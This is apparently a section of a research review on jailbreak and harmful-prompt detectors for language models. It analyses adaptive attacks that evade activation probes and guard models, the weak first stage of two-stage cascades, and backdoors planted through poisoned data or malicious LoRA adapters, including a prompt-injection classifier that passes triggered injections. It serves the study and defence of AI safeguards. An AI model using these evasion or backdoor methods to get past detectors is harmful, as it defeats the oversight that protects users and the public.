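An attacker with full access raised the chance that VLMGuard ranks a harmful prompt below a harmless one from 8% to 18%. This is a moderate loss against such a strong attacker, but Fang and colleagues limited the attack to 20 steps and did not change the text. An attacker who had more computing time or also changed the text might do better.

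VLMGuard may score higher when the request moves into the image because it picks up on the unusual format, so the higher score probably does not mean that it resists this attack especially well. Fang and colleagues describe converting only the malicious prompts, which then all had the same layout and the same short accompanying text. A fairer test would convert the harmless prompts too.

In another test, the attacker could see the detector's score for 20 rewordings of each malicious prompt and choose the five that scored lowest. The chosen rewordings still averaged 0.89 on VLMGuard's 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.64 for HiddenDetect and 0.63 for ASTRA. These averages are hard to compare because detectors use their scales differently. An attacker also needs only one rewording to pass, and an average may not show whether one did.

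These figures don't include miss rates at thresholds a service might use. On a related test set without any attack, VLMGuard had an area under the curve of 0.94 but caught only 75% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, and 33% at 0.1%. A drop to 0.82 could mean many more misses at such thresholds.

HiddenDetect and ASTRA may have collapsed because the attack transferred to them. Fang and colleagues define the full-access attack using only VLMGuard's score. If they reused the same altered images on HiddenDetect and ASTRA, an attack designed for one detector also worked on two others built on the same backbone, and harmed them more than its target. If they attacked each detector separately, the results show only that HiddenDetect and ASTRA are weaker than VLMGuard.

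VLMGuard would suit a direct test of inheritance because its network can use activations from either the model that answers the user or a separate small model. Researchers could build attacks against several chat models and compare miss rates in both arrangements, keeping the detector unchanged.

A detector can also look for signs of tampering. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) showed that an activation-based detector with a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings often failed against attacks designed to evade it. They built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, which measures the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, giving 15 numbers per prompt. It flags a prompt if these numbers are far, by Mahalanobis distance, from those typical of ordinary prompts, whether harmless or harmful. It needs no adversarial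 prompts for calibration.

The replacement had an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 against the attack that had defeated the original detector. That attack had a different target, so Derya and Sunar also designed attacks against the replacement, assuming full knowledge of it. The best of these succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

If their explanation is right, sharing a backbone with the guarded model is an advantage for the detector rather than a source of inherited weaknesses. To get a harmful answer, the attacker has to suppress the refusal signal in the guarded model, but to get past the detector, the attacker has to keep that signal looking normal at several layers and tokens. These aims conflict because the detector measures the signal that the attack has to disturb, which a detector on an unrelated backbone could not do.

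The result needs independent confirmation because the same people designed the defence and the attacks on it. They focused on attacks that add an optimised string to the request, and attacks that work by persuasion may leave a different trace or none. Other researchers had already evaded detectors that apply the Mahalanobis distance to raw activations, so the distance alone offers little protection. Derya and Sunar treat robustness as an empirical question and do not attribute it to the number of measurements.

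### Chat-model attacks on stand-alone detectors

The rate at which a stand-alone detector misses attacks aimed at chat models gives some idea of how often a detector would fail without a shared backbone. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested 15 defences on 2,220 malicious and 19,870 harmless prompts. The malicious prompts include widely shared prompts for getting around ChatGPT's refusals, prompts optimised against the Vicuna 13B chat model, and plain harmful requests. The table shows results for three detectors and, for comparison, how often Vicuna itself refused. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

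| Defence | Built on | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | DeBERTa | 73% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 | 31% | 1.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | Granite 3.0 | 8% | 3.6% |
| Vicuna 13B's own refusals | Llama 2 | 39% | 6.9% |

Many attacks aimed at chat models evidently evade detectors too, though how many depends strongly on the detector. The malicious set mixes attacks with plain harmful requests, so none of these rates cleanly measures how often attacks transfer. Protect AI's detector targets prompt attacks and may ignore plain harmful requests, in which case its 73% rate overstates its weakness against attacks.

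Performance also varied with the source of the prompts. Llama Guard 2 missed 27% of the malicious prompts in the main collection and 50% in a smaller collection of 376. A DeBERTa classifier that Zizzo and colleagues trained on part of the main collection missed 9% in the smaller one, at a false positive rate of about 3%. This classifier takes up 371 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for Llama Guard 2. They suggest that either the public datasets represent attacks well enough for simple classifiers to compete, or the datasets are too narrow to show what larger detectors can do. The second explanation is plausible because many public attack prompts resemble each other.

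Zizzo and colleagues also point out that the right detector depends on the model it guards, because a detector catches some of the same attacks that the model already refuses. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate may catch mostly attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

Testing the same requests with and without an attack separates the effect of the attack from the difficulty of the request. *DecipherGuard* (2025) applied ten types of attack to 1,879 unsafe prompts, producing 18,790 altered versions. Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 18% on the originals to 43% on the altered versions. The paper's own detector, designed with such attacks in mind, missed 6%. It also matters whether the altered prompts still work on a chat model, because an attacker gains nothing from a request the model can't understand.

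Neither study shows that detectors inherit weaknesses from the models they guard. Llama Guard shares no backbone with Vicuna or ChatGPT, yet it missed many of the prompts that people wrote or optimised for those models. An adapter-based detector that missed 30% or 40% of similar prompts might be no worse than a separate one.

### Repairing a detector with an adapter

In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small adapter can remove weaknesses while the backbone's weights stay frozen. They started from Llama Guard 2 and 3, both with 8 billion parameters, and used twelve published attack methods that add text, replace words or rewrite whole sentences. The attacks nearly always changed the detectors' verdicts.

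Lv and colleagues compared original and attacked texts layer by layer in Llama Guard 3 to find where the attacks take effect. The embeddings of attacked texts already differed from those of the originals, and the gap grew with depth. When they converted each layer's activations into probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", the results for the two versions looked the same up to layer 27 and then diverged sharply over the last five layers. The model also spread its attention more thinly over attacked texts, so important words received less of it. Lv and colleagues conclude that noise enters at the embeddings and grows until it changes the decision, and that a repair should start early in the model.

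This diagnosis is less certain than it sounds. Any change of words changes the embeddings, so a shift there does not show whether the alteration was harmful. The probabilities come from applying the final output head to layers that were not meant for it, and they may carry little information before the last few layers. The curves may therefore separate where the verdict becomes readable through the output head, which is not necessarily where the attack takes effect.

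The adapter changes the embeddings x to

x̃ = x + γΔ(x), with Δ(x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

where W₁ reduces each embedding from 4,096 numbers to 512, σ sets negative values to zero, and W₂ expands the result to full length again. The scale γ starts at or near zero, so the detector initially behaves as before. This part has about 4.2 million weights, or 0.05% of the backbone. Unlike LoRA, it adds a new step to the computation, with a nonlinearity, and does not modify an existing weight matrix. Two further parts adjust the attention scores at regular intervals through the network and filter out rapid variation between neighbouring tokens in the first few layers. Together they add less than 0.1% to the parameters and about 2% to the running time.

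Lv and colleagues give a first-order argument for why the adapter should remove noise. If an attack changes the embeddings by a small amount ε, the adapted embeddings change by about

(I + γJ)ε

where J is the matrix of derivatives of Δ and I is the identity matrix. The noise shrinks considerably only if γJε nearly cancels ε. They argue that it does because γ is below 1 and the narrow middle of the adapter keeps J small. But if γJ is small, the sum is close to ε and most of the noise remains. The case for the adapter therefore rests on the experiments.

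The adapted detector trained on 600 examples, half original texts and half attacked ones, from the same three datasets as the test items. It learned to match the original detector's output, presumably its output on the unaltered text. The table shows average accuracy over the twelve attacks, calculated from the published results.

| Test set | Llama Guard 3, original | Llama Guard 3, adapted | Llama Guard 2, original | Llama Guard 2, adapted |
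|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 5% | 95% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 15% | 84% |
| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 1% | 78% |

The gains are very large, though the abstract's figure of about 95% holds for only one of the three test sets. Sentence rewriting remained the hardest attack for Llama Guard 3, which had accuracies of 73% and 66% against two such methods on AdvBench. Each combination of attack and dataset had 100 examples, so an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. STShield, a competing method that Lv and colleagues re-implemented, averaged around 70% with Llama Guard 3.

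In a separate test on BeaverTails with five of the attacks, the embedding adapter alone reached an average accuracy of 66%. Adding the attention adjustment at every fifth layer raised this to 97%. Much of the benefit came from changes deeper in the network, which is evidence against the idea that cleaning up the embeddings solves most of the problem.

On unaltered texts, accuracy fell from 100% to 92% for Llama Guard 3 and to 94% for Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 3 was bound to start at 100% because Lv and colleagues kept an item only if Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check all agreed on its label. This selection also removed difficult items, so the adapted detector made mistakes on 8% of texts that were easy enough for all three to agree on. If most of these mistakes were false alarms, a public service could not use the detector at this threshold, but accuracy alone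 does not distinguish false alarms from misses.

The results on attacked texts have a similar problem. An accuracy close to zero on a two-way choice is far below guessing, which suggests that the attacks searched for versions that changed the original detector's verdict. Lv and colleagues then tested the adapted detector on attacked texts, but do not describe attacking it anew. The 87% to 94% for Llama Guard 3 would then measure transfer, meaning that few attacks on the original detector still work after the change. The same was true of the chat models that AnchorRep defended, and some of those remained weak against attacks aimed at them directly.

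Gamma-Guard's adapted detector shares more than 99.9% of its weights with the original, yet most attacks that defeated the original no longer worked. A detector with a frozen backbone evidently need not inherit the backbone's weaknesses. However, this adapter was trained on examples of the same attacks. A LoRA detector trained only on ordinary harmful and harmless text gets no such training signal to correct its backbone's mistakes.

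Full adversarial training is more demanding than what Lv and colleagues did. It minimises

average over examples x of [ max over allowed changes δ of loss(x + δ) ]

by constructing new attacks against the current weights throughout training. With an adapter, only the added weights can change in response. Training that may also change the backbone can always reach at least as low a loss on the training examples, because it could leave the backbone as it is. On new attacks the order could be reversed, since a model with billions of adjustable weights can easily overfit 600 examples. Lv and colleagues did not train a fully fine-tuned detector on the same examples, so their experiment does not show what freezing the backbone costs in robustness.

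### Why fixed attack sets overstate robustness

Most of the miss rates above come from fixed lists of attacks, but a real attacker can try again. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 attempts it is 92%. Attempts are rarely independent, so the true figures may be lower, but an attacker who learns from each failure can also do better. If the service reveals the detector's score, the attacker can tell even from a failed attempt whether a change helped.

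Attacks in fixed lists also tend to target only the chat model and affect the detector's score by chance, whereas an adaptive attacker targets both. Developers often train a detector on the same public attacks that later appear in its tests, so a low miss rate may partly reflect this overlap.

The original JBShield shows how large the difference can be. Stand-alone detectors have the same problem. Lv and colleagues cite 2025 research reporting that attackers got past commercial detectors in 90% to 100% of attempts. Human testers who keep attacking a working system, as in Anthropic's red-teaming, also adapt to what they observe, even without access to the weights.

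In most of these tests, stand-alone detectors shared no backbone with the guarded model, so high success rates against an adapter-based detector would prove little about inheritance by themselves. High rates could even hide inheritance, because if adaptive attacks succeed almost every time against both a shared-backbone detector and an unrelated one, the difference of differences will be close to zero whatever the backbone contributes. A better measure in that case is the work each success takes, such as the number of attempts or the amount of computation. The factor of 13 that Derya and Sunar report is a measure of this kind, and a comparison between shared and unrelated backbones could use the same measure.

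## Poisoned data and backdoors in adapters and base models

An attacker can also plant a weakness before anyone uses the detector. Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Untargeted poisoning, such as giving many examples the wrong label, makes a model less accurate in general. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. The model behaves normally on other inputs. A backdoored detector would pass harmful prompts that contain the trigger.

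A backdoor can get into an adapter-based detector through the frozen backbone or through the adapter. If the backbone already has a backdoor, the adapter may leave it in place, and the guarded model could have the same one, which would be a clear case of inheritance. An adapter can have a backdoor because someone poisoned its training data or published a malicious adapter. That weakness is not inherited, since the same data could backdoor a detector on any backbone.

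### Backdoors already in the backbone

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a backdoor in a language model survives when the model is trained as a classifier on clean data. They planted backdoors by full fine-tuning on poisoned data, then trained the models further on clean data with full fine-tuning, LoRA or similar lightweight methods. The tasks were to judge whether reviews were positive and whether sentences were grammatical. The table shows how often the trigger still worked on film reviews with BERT, a small language model, when the attacker had poisoned it with a different set of reviews.

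| Trigger | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 78% | 100% |
| A fixed sentence | 68% | 100% |
| A type of sentence structure | 68% | 79% |

Full fine-tuning weakened the three backdoors but did not remove them, while LoRA left two of them fully working. The difference was larger for a LLaMA model with the fixed-sentence trigger, which worked 14% of the time after full fine-tuning and nearly always after LoRA. BERT's accuracy on clean reviews was 92% to 93% with either method, so measuring it would not have revealed the remaining backdoors.

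These classifiers were not security detectors, and the backdoors may have been unusually likely to survive because the attacker had prepared each backbone for the same kind of task that the clean training then taught. In a similar set-up, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) found that poisoned BERT models already classified 76% and 86% of clean test items correctly before any clean training, so an adapter had little left to learn. A detector usually gets a new output head and a new task, so a backdoor that makes a chat model comply might not affect the detector's score unless the attacker anticipated that someone would build a detector on that backbone.

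The usual explanation for LoRA's weakness here is that a low-rank update has too little capacity to overwrite a backdoor. Luong and Chen argue instead that the update is too weak and poorly aimed. They analyse a single frozen matrix W that contains a backdoor, plus an adapter ΔW multiplied by a scale s, which is α/r in the LoRA formula. The correct label wins on a triggered input when s exceeds

s* = [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × [σ(W) / σ(ΔW)]

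where σ is a matrix's largest singular value, the most that it can stretch any input. The three ρ values lie between 0 and 1. ρ_bd measures how strongly W favours the attacker's label when the trigger is present, ρ_cl how strongly the adapter favours the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr how much the trigger can disturb the adapter's contribution. The result requires ρ_cl to be larger than ρ_tr.

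If σ(W) is 20 times σ(ΔW) and the ρ values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.15, the threshold is (0.5 / 0.25) × 20 = 40. The LoRA-Guard setting of rank 32 and α of 64 gives a scale of 2. The formula is reliable only if ρ_bd is the backdoor's actual strength. Luong and Chen assume only a lower bound on it, so the true threshold could be higher.

One study found that the largest singular values of LoRA updates were far below those of the pretrained weights throughout BERT and RoBERTa models. It proposes a modified training method that strengthens the update and turns it away from the pretrained model's main directions, and reports that the method substantially reduces attack success.

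A backdoor's persistence can also help a defender find it. Zhao and colleagues trained a second adapter on the poisoned backbone using random labels. This adapter made low-confidence predictions on ordinary reviews because it had learned nothing useful about them, but its predictions on reviews containing the trigger were still confident. Rejecting inputs that received confident predictions cut the attack success rate on the LoRA classifier from 100% to 8% for the rare-word trigger and from 100% to 18% for the fixed sentence. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by 2 and 6 points respectively.

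### Poisoned training data

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, studied a clean backbone with poisoned training data. Their theory looks at how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. This depends on the inner product of the gradients for the two examples, known as the neural tangent kernel. If a layer receives activations h and h′ for the two examples, the part of the kernel that comes from training this layer is

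hᵀh′ for full fine-tuning and hᵀPᵀPh′ for LoRA

where P is the adapter matrix that squeezes the activations down to r numbers. In the version they analyse, P starts with small random values and the adapter's other matrix starts at zero. PᵀP removes all but r directions, and the usual initialisation shrinks those that remain to about a third. The activations of BERT-large, their main test model, have 1,024 numbers, so a rank-8 adapter initially responds to eight directions out of 1,024.

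Because LoRA changes the weights in only a few directions, it has less room to learn a separate rule for triggered inputs and should resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning. Untargeted poisoning needs no separate rule, and Liang and colleagues argue that wrong labels disturb LoRA's decision surface more easily because it is simpler. This second prediction is less convincing because their general measure implies that poisoned data change a LoRA model less than a fully fine-tuned one. They therefore need another argument for why untargeted poisoning would do more damage. The theory also assumes extremely wide networks whose kernel stays fixed during training.

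The experiments mostly matched both predictions. Liang and colleagues trained BERT-large on six binary language classification tasks, five times per setting. When they flipped labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning. The gap was small for film reviews but larger for two tasks about questions, and grew with the share of flipped labels. Under a simple backdoor attack, LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning, though the two were about equal on the grammar task. The table gives average accuracy under four other backdoor attacks.

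| Backdoor attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| Poisoned examples with correct labels | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Trigger in the task instruction | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Writing style as the trigger | 75.3% | 85.5% |

LoRA scored higher each time, but only two of the gaps are large, and on the instruction attack both methods were close to chance. LoRA's advantage was smaller on Llama 3.2 3B, a generative model closer to the backbones of current detectors. Three backdoors meant to bypass a chat model's refusals worked 85% to 89% of the time after LoRA and 87% to 93% after full fine-tuning. The percentages are consistent with a test of 99 prompts, which would make the differences six, four and two prompts, too few to establish an advantage.

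A higher rank made LoRA behave more like full fine-tuning. In tests with ranks from 4 to 512, low ranks resisted backdoors better but suffered more from flipped labels, especially below rank 16 on film reviews. Low-rank runs also used a learning rate ten times that of high-rank runs, which may account for some of the difference. Giving P smaller random starting values improved resistance to backdoors but, contrary to the theory, hardly affected untargeted poisoning. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because the weights move away from their starting values during training.

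The results on flipped labels may matter even without an attacker. Datasets of harmful content contain many accidental labelling mistakes, and a low-rank detector may be more sensitive to them than a fully fine-tuned one.

Zhao and colleagues found LoRA worse than full fine-tuning against backdoors already in the base model, while Liang and colleagues found it better against backdoors introduced by poisoned fine-tuning data. An adapter changes the model less than full fine-tuning does, so it is less likely to remove an existing backdoor and may also be slower to learn a new one.

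### A backdoored security detector

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies an adapter that was itself a security classifier. The rank-16 adapter, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was trained to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an application's instructions. Poisoning a few percent of the training examples was enough to make it let through all 60 injections in the test set when they contained the trigger. On the ordinary test set, it was 95.7% accurate, the same as an adapter trained on clean data.

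Standard accuracy tests would therefore not have revealed the backdoor. Lelle also found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples. With the same amount of poisoned data, the backdoor worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed. Liang and colleagues found a similar effect of rank. A low rank offers some protection if someone tampers with a developer's data, but an attacker who trains and publishes the adapter can choose the rank.

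A defender can look for a backdoor by adding many phrases to known injections and checking whether any phrase makes the detector miss far more of them. Lelle tried this on 34 adapters, 30 of them poisoned. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, the method separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly. Without such phrases, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic, and the adapters it missed had weak backdoors. It is hard to choose phrases that cover every likely trigger because backdoors respond to different kinds of words. The adapter on one backbone reacted to a rare word in the trigger phrase, while the adapter on another reacted to a common one.

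The false positive rate of this check is almost unknown, because the test included only four clean adapters and Lelle set the thresholds so that none of them was flagged.

### Inspecting an adapter's weights

Other checks examine the weights without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reason that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate an adapter's update in a few directions. One of their measures divides the largest singular value by the sum of all the singular values. An update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 scores 0.8, while one with 4, 3 and 3 scores 0.4.

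They computed five such measures for each of four attention matrices in one layer and trained a logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers. For each of three model families, they built the classifier using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. It made no mistakes in any family, but with only 50 clean test adapters per family, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

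The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the adapters used to build the classifier, so the test shows that the classifier recognises new examples of familiar attacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not try to evade the check, for instance by spreading the update over more directions. None of the clean test adapters was trained as a classifier. A clean detector adapter has only two possible answers, so it learns a fairly simple rule and might look more suspicious than an adapter trained to follow instructions or solve mathematical problems.

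Weight checks also depend on the backbone. Lelle found that the variation in update size across the model's matrices was enough alone to separate clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the measure's area under the ROC curve fell to 0.65, because the random starting weights affected it more than the poisoning did. The check with added phrases carried over to the larger model with the same threshold.

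### Monitoring an adapter while it runs

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, screen individual inputs, which lets a service keep using an adapter it does not fully trust. Their method monitors the r numbers inside the adapter, after it has squeezed the activations and before it expands them again. A trigger tends to produce a large spike there at a few tokens. If M is the largest magnitude over all tokens of a prompt and ā is the average, the spike score at one place in the network is

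M × log(1 + M/ā)

If the average is 1, the score is 2.2 for a maximum of 2 and 11.7 for a maximum of 6. LoRAScan runs 40 clean prompts and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. For each prompt it checks, it averages the standardised scores from these matrices and rejects the prompt if the average is unusually high compared with those of the clean prompts.

Obidov and colleagues tested 75 backdoored adapters on five chat models. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered inputs and wrongly rejected 3.41% of the same number of clean ones. Monitoring all the adapted matrices caught only 81% of triggered inputs, so detection depends heavily on which matrices are monitored. Screening took about 30 milliseconds per prompt.

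A false positive rate of 3.41% is high for a public service. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, LoRAScan would reject about 340 clean prompts for each triggered one. If the scores of clean prompts followed a normal distribution, the threshold would have let through about 99.9% of them. The actual false positive rate was over 20 times what this assumption implies, and it ranged from 0.2% to 7.3% across combinations of model and backdoor type.

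All 75 adapters were for generating text, and none was a detector. The method also assumes a clean backbone, and Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to produce smaller spikes.

Further training on clean data reduced the average rate at which triggers worked from 97% to 9%. On Llama 3, however, a backdoor for getting past refusals still worked 52% of the time, and the retrained model also answered 52% of harmful requests without the trigger, up from 3% before retraining.

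### Choosing a detector adapter

Lelle's test shows that measuring a downloaded detector adapter's accuracy cannot rule out a backdoor. Checking the weights or testing with added phrases can expose some backdoors, but a clean result is weak evidence unless the check was calibrated on clean detector adapters for the same backbone. LoRAScan needs the adapter's own activations, so anyone who plans to use it should not merge the adapter into the backbone.

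Training a new adapter on trusted data is often a practical alternative, since it can take only a few hours. This avoids the risk of a malicious adapter, but the backbone may still contain a backdoor. Checking that the backbone's files match the published ones rules out later tampering, but not a backdoor already present at release.

A detector built on an unrelated backbone from another developer would help, because an attacker would need to plant a backdoor in each backbone and trigger both with the same input. However, it requires keeping a second model in memory, which adapter-based detectors are meant to avoid.

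## Red-teaming and production tests at Anthropic

Anthropic tested its shared-backbone detectors on stored prompts in 2025, and later tested an improved version against paid attackers and on live traffic. These detectors are linear probes and a retrained final layer, which share even more with the guarded model than a LoRA detector does. Google DeepMind has published a similar study of probes for Gemini.

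### Tests on stored prompts

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their 2025 detectors to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. The training set had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models wrote all of them, following a list of permitted and forbidden content. Automatic transformations then put prompts into other languages, ciphers or known attack templates.

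About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions, disguised by a mixture of familiar transformations and ones left out of training. The other 2,500 came from human red-teamers, who attack a system at its developer's request. These prompts had all drawn a harmful answer from a Claude 3.5 model. Many of the harmless test prompts merely sound dangerous, so the false positive rates are higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

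The main score is the area described earlier, measured over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. This scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% 50% of the weight, compared with 9% on a linear scale.

On this score, retraining only the last layer did about as well as a separate detector that uses 25% as much computation as the guarded model. A probe that used the highest running average over the prompt ranked between separate detectors that use 2% and 9%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate detector, which uses 0.6%. The figures for the probe (0.1%) and the retrained layer (4.25%) are the illustrative ones given earlier, but one layer of a large model clearly uses less than a quarter of the model's computation.

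Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. The retrained detectors also fitted the synthetic training data noticeably worse than separate detectors with equal test scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger backbone helped the retrained detectors generalise to unfamiliar prompts. If so, sharing a large guarded model gives a detector an advantage over a small separate one, though a separate detector as large as the guarded model did slightly better than the retrained detectors.

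These tests provide little evidence about whether detectors inherit the weaknesses of the models they guard. The red-teamers attacked Claude 3.5 models, but the probes and retrained layers were part of a Claude 3 model, so the prompts were not designed against the detectors' own backbone. The separate detectors all came from the Claude 3 family too, so there was no unrelated backbone for comparison. The red-teamers also did not target these detectors, so the tests do not show whether probes do worse under direct attack, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn they might.

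### Two stages, their cost and their weak point

A cheap detector can also decide which prompts a more expensive one needs to check. If the first stage costs C₁ per prompt, the second costs C₂, and the first passes on a share f of harmless prompts, the average cost is

C = C₁ + f × C₂

The formula ignores harmful prompts because they are a negligible part of real traffic. If a probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's computation and passes 5% of prompts to a detector as large as the guarded model, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%. Replacing that detector with the one that uses 25% of the guarded model's computation lowers the total to 1.35%.

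The second stage uses most of the compute, so a better first stage can make up for its own extra compute by passing on less traffic. The retrained layer uses 4.15 percentage points more compute than the probe. With a full-size second stage, it must pass on at least 4.15 percentage points less of the traffic to make up the difference. If the probe passes on 5%, for example, the layer can pass on at most 0.85%. In the tests, both first stages cut compute more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. When total compute was below 5%, the probe was the better choice.

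In some settings the two stages together scored slightly higher than the second, more compute-intensive detector alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the stages making different errors. The first stage discards some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged by mistake, and at a low threshold it discards few harmful ones.

That advantage may not survive a deliberate attack, because the second stage never receives a prompt that the first has cleared. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of harmful prompts and the second misses m₂ of those it receives, the whole system misses

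m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

With m₁ at 2% and m₂ at 5%, the total miss rate is 6.9%. If an attacker finds a kind of disguise that raises m₁ to 60%, the total rises to 62%, and even a perfect second stage would only lower it to 60%. The attacker needs to fool only the first detector, which uses less compute and is probably the easier of the two to fool.

A detector is harder to evade if it escalates flagged prompts for further checks instead of blocking them itself. A detector that blocks prompts can flag perhaps one harmless prompt in a thousand, but one that escalates them can flag one in twenty. It can therefore use a much lower threshold, and the attacker has to push the score below it. How much this helps depends on how far an attack can move the score, which a test on stored prompts does not measure.

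### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

In the final system of Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a probe to check all traffic. The probe scores the prompt and the answer so far together, at every point while the model generates its answer.

The probe uses activations from every layer, whereas the 2025 probes used only one. It still takes little compute. The researchers estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

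Training a detector to score unfinished answers raises a difficulty, because the label applies to the whole exchange. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score during the harmless part. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first average the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄ₜ at each token t. Each token's error then counts with the weight

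wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens and τ is 1. If an exchange had only two scored tokens, with smoothed scores of 3 and −2, the first would get 99.3% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless one, nearly all the weight falls on whichever token looks most suspicious, which is the token that would cause a false alarm.

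The first test of this probe used Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7,000 exchanges on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, produced by human red-teamers who had not contributed to the training data. Each detector was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that setting, the attack success rate with the probe was about 1.4%. This rate rose when the probe used fewer layers. The probe outperformed the smaller of two separate detectors and almost matched the larger, which Anthropic had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a problem for researchers.

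The 1.4% is hard to compare with other detectors' miss rates because an attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful and the probe never flagged the exchange. If the 7,000 exchanges included many failed attempts, the figure is closer to the share of all exchanges in which the model and the probe both failed than to the share of harmful answers that the probe missed.

### Combining the probe with an external detector

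Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how the probe and the two separate detectors ranked the attack attempts. The two separate detectors' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to that of the larger separate detector. Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the larger separate detector also reduced attack success much more than averaging the raw scores of the two separate detectors. The probe and the larger separate detector therefore complement each other, although all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data.

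The researchers used the test exchanges to choose the weights for each average, which inflates the results somewhat. For the pair that included the probe, equal weights were close to the best, so the effect there is probably small.

How a detector uses its backbone may matter more than which backbone it has. The two separate detectors also had different backbones, one about a third the size of the other, but their scores were more alike. A probe computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations at all layers, while the separate detectors are fine-tuned models that process the text themselves. Having the same developer could also make the separate detectors alike. None of these comparisons measures whether the probe fails on the same inputs as the guarded model.

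The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses that model's activations. When the probe's score exceeds the escalation threshold, the Haiku-based detector scores the exchange too, and the decision rests on

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_external

If the probe gives a raw score of 1 and the external detector gives 4, the result is 2.35, so a high score from the external detector can turn a mildly suspicious probe score into a refusal. An attack that fools only the external detector still has to get past the probe. But the external detector has no influence when the probe's score stays below the escalation threshold, so an attack that fools the probe thoroughly avoids the second check. If probes inherit weaknesses from the guarded model, those weaknesses would matter most at this first stage.

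### Red-teaming the complete system

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers up to $35,000 for attacks on the defended model, which they could reach only through its API. They tried to get it to answer eight harmful questions. An automatic grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would give, and counted it as a success if it had at least half as much of the required detail. The comparison is needed because some attacks also make the model less capable. Anthropic reports that some attacks reduced accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%.

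An attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and one that worked on all eight counted as a universal attack. The table gives the results for four successive systems.

| System | Includes the probe | Added computing (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for prompt and answer | No | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
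| One detector for the whole exchange | No | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small separate detector, then a larger one | No | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and separate detector | Yes | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Different versions of the paper's abstract describe different rows. An earlier version reported a 5.4-fold reduction in compute compared with the single exchange detector, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 red-teaming queries. The first two figures match the third row (150 / 27.8 = 5.4), which has no probe. The current abstract, in the ICLR 2026 proceedings, reports a 40-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Those figures belong to the last row, so the red-teamed system included the probe.

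The red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, after 30 hours of work. No attack succeeded on all eight questions.

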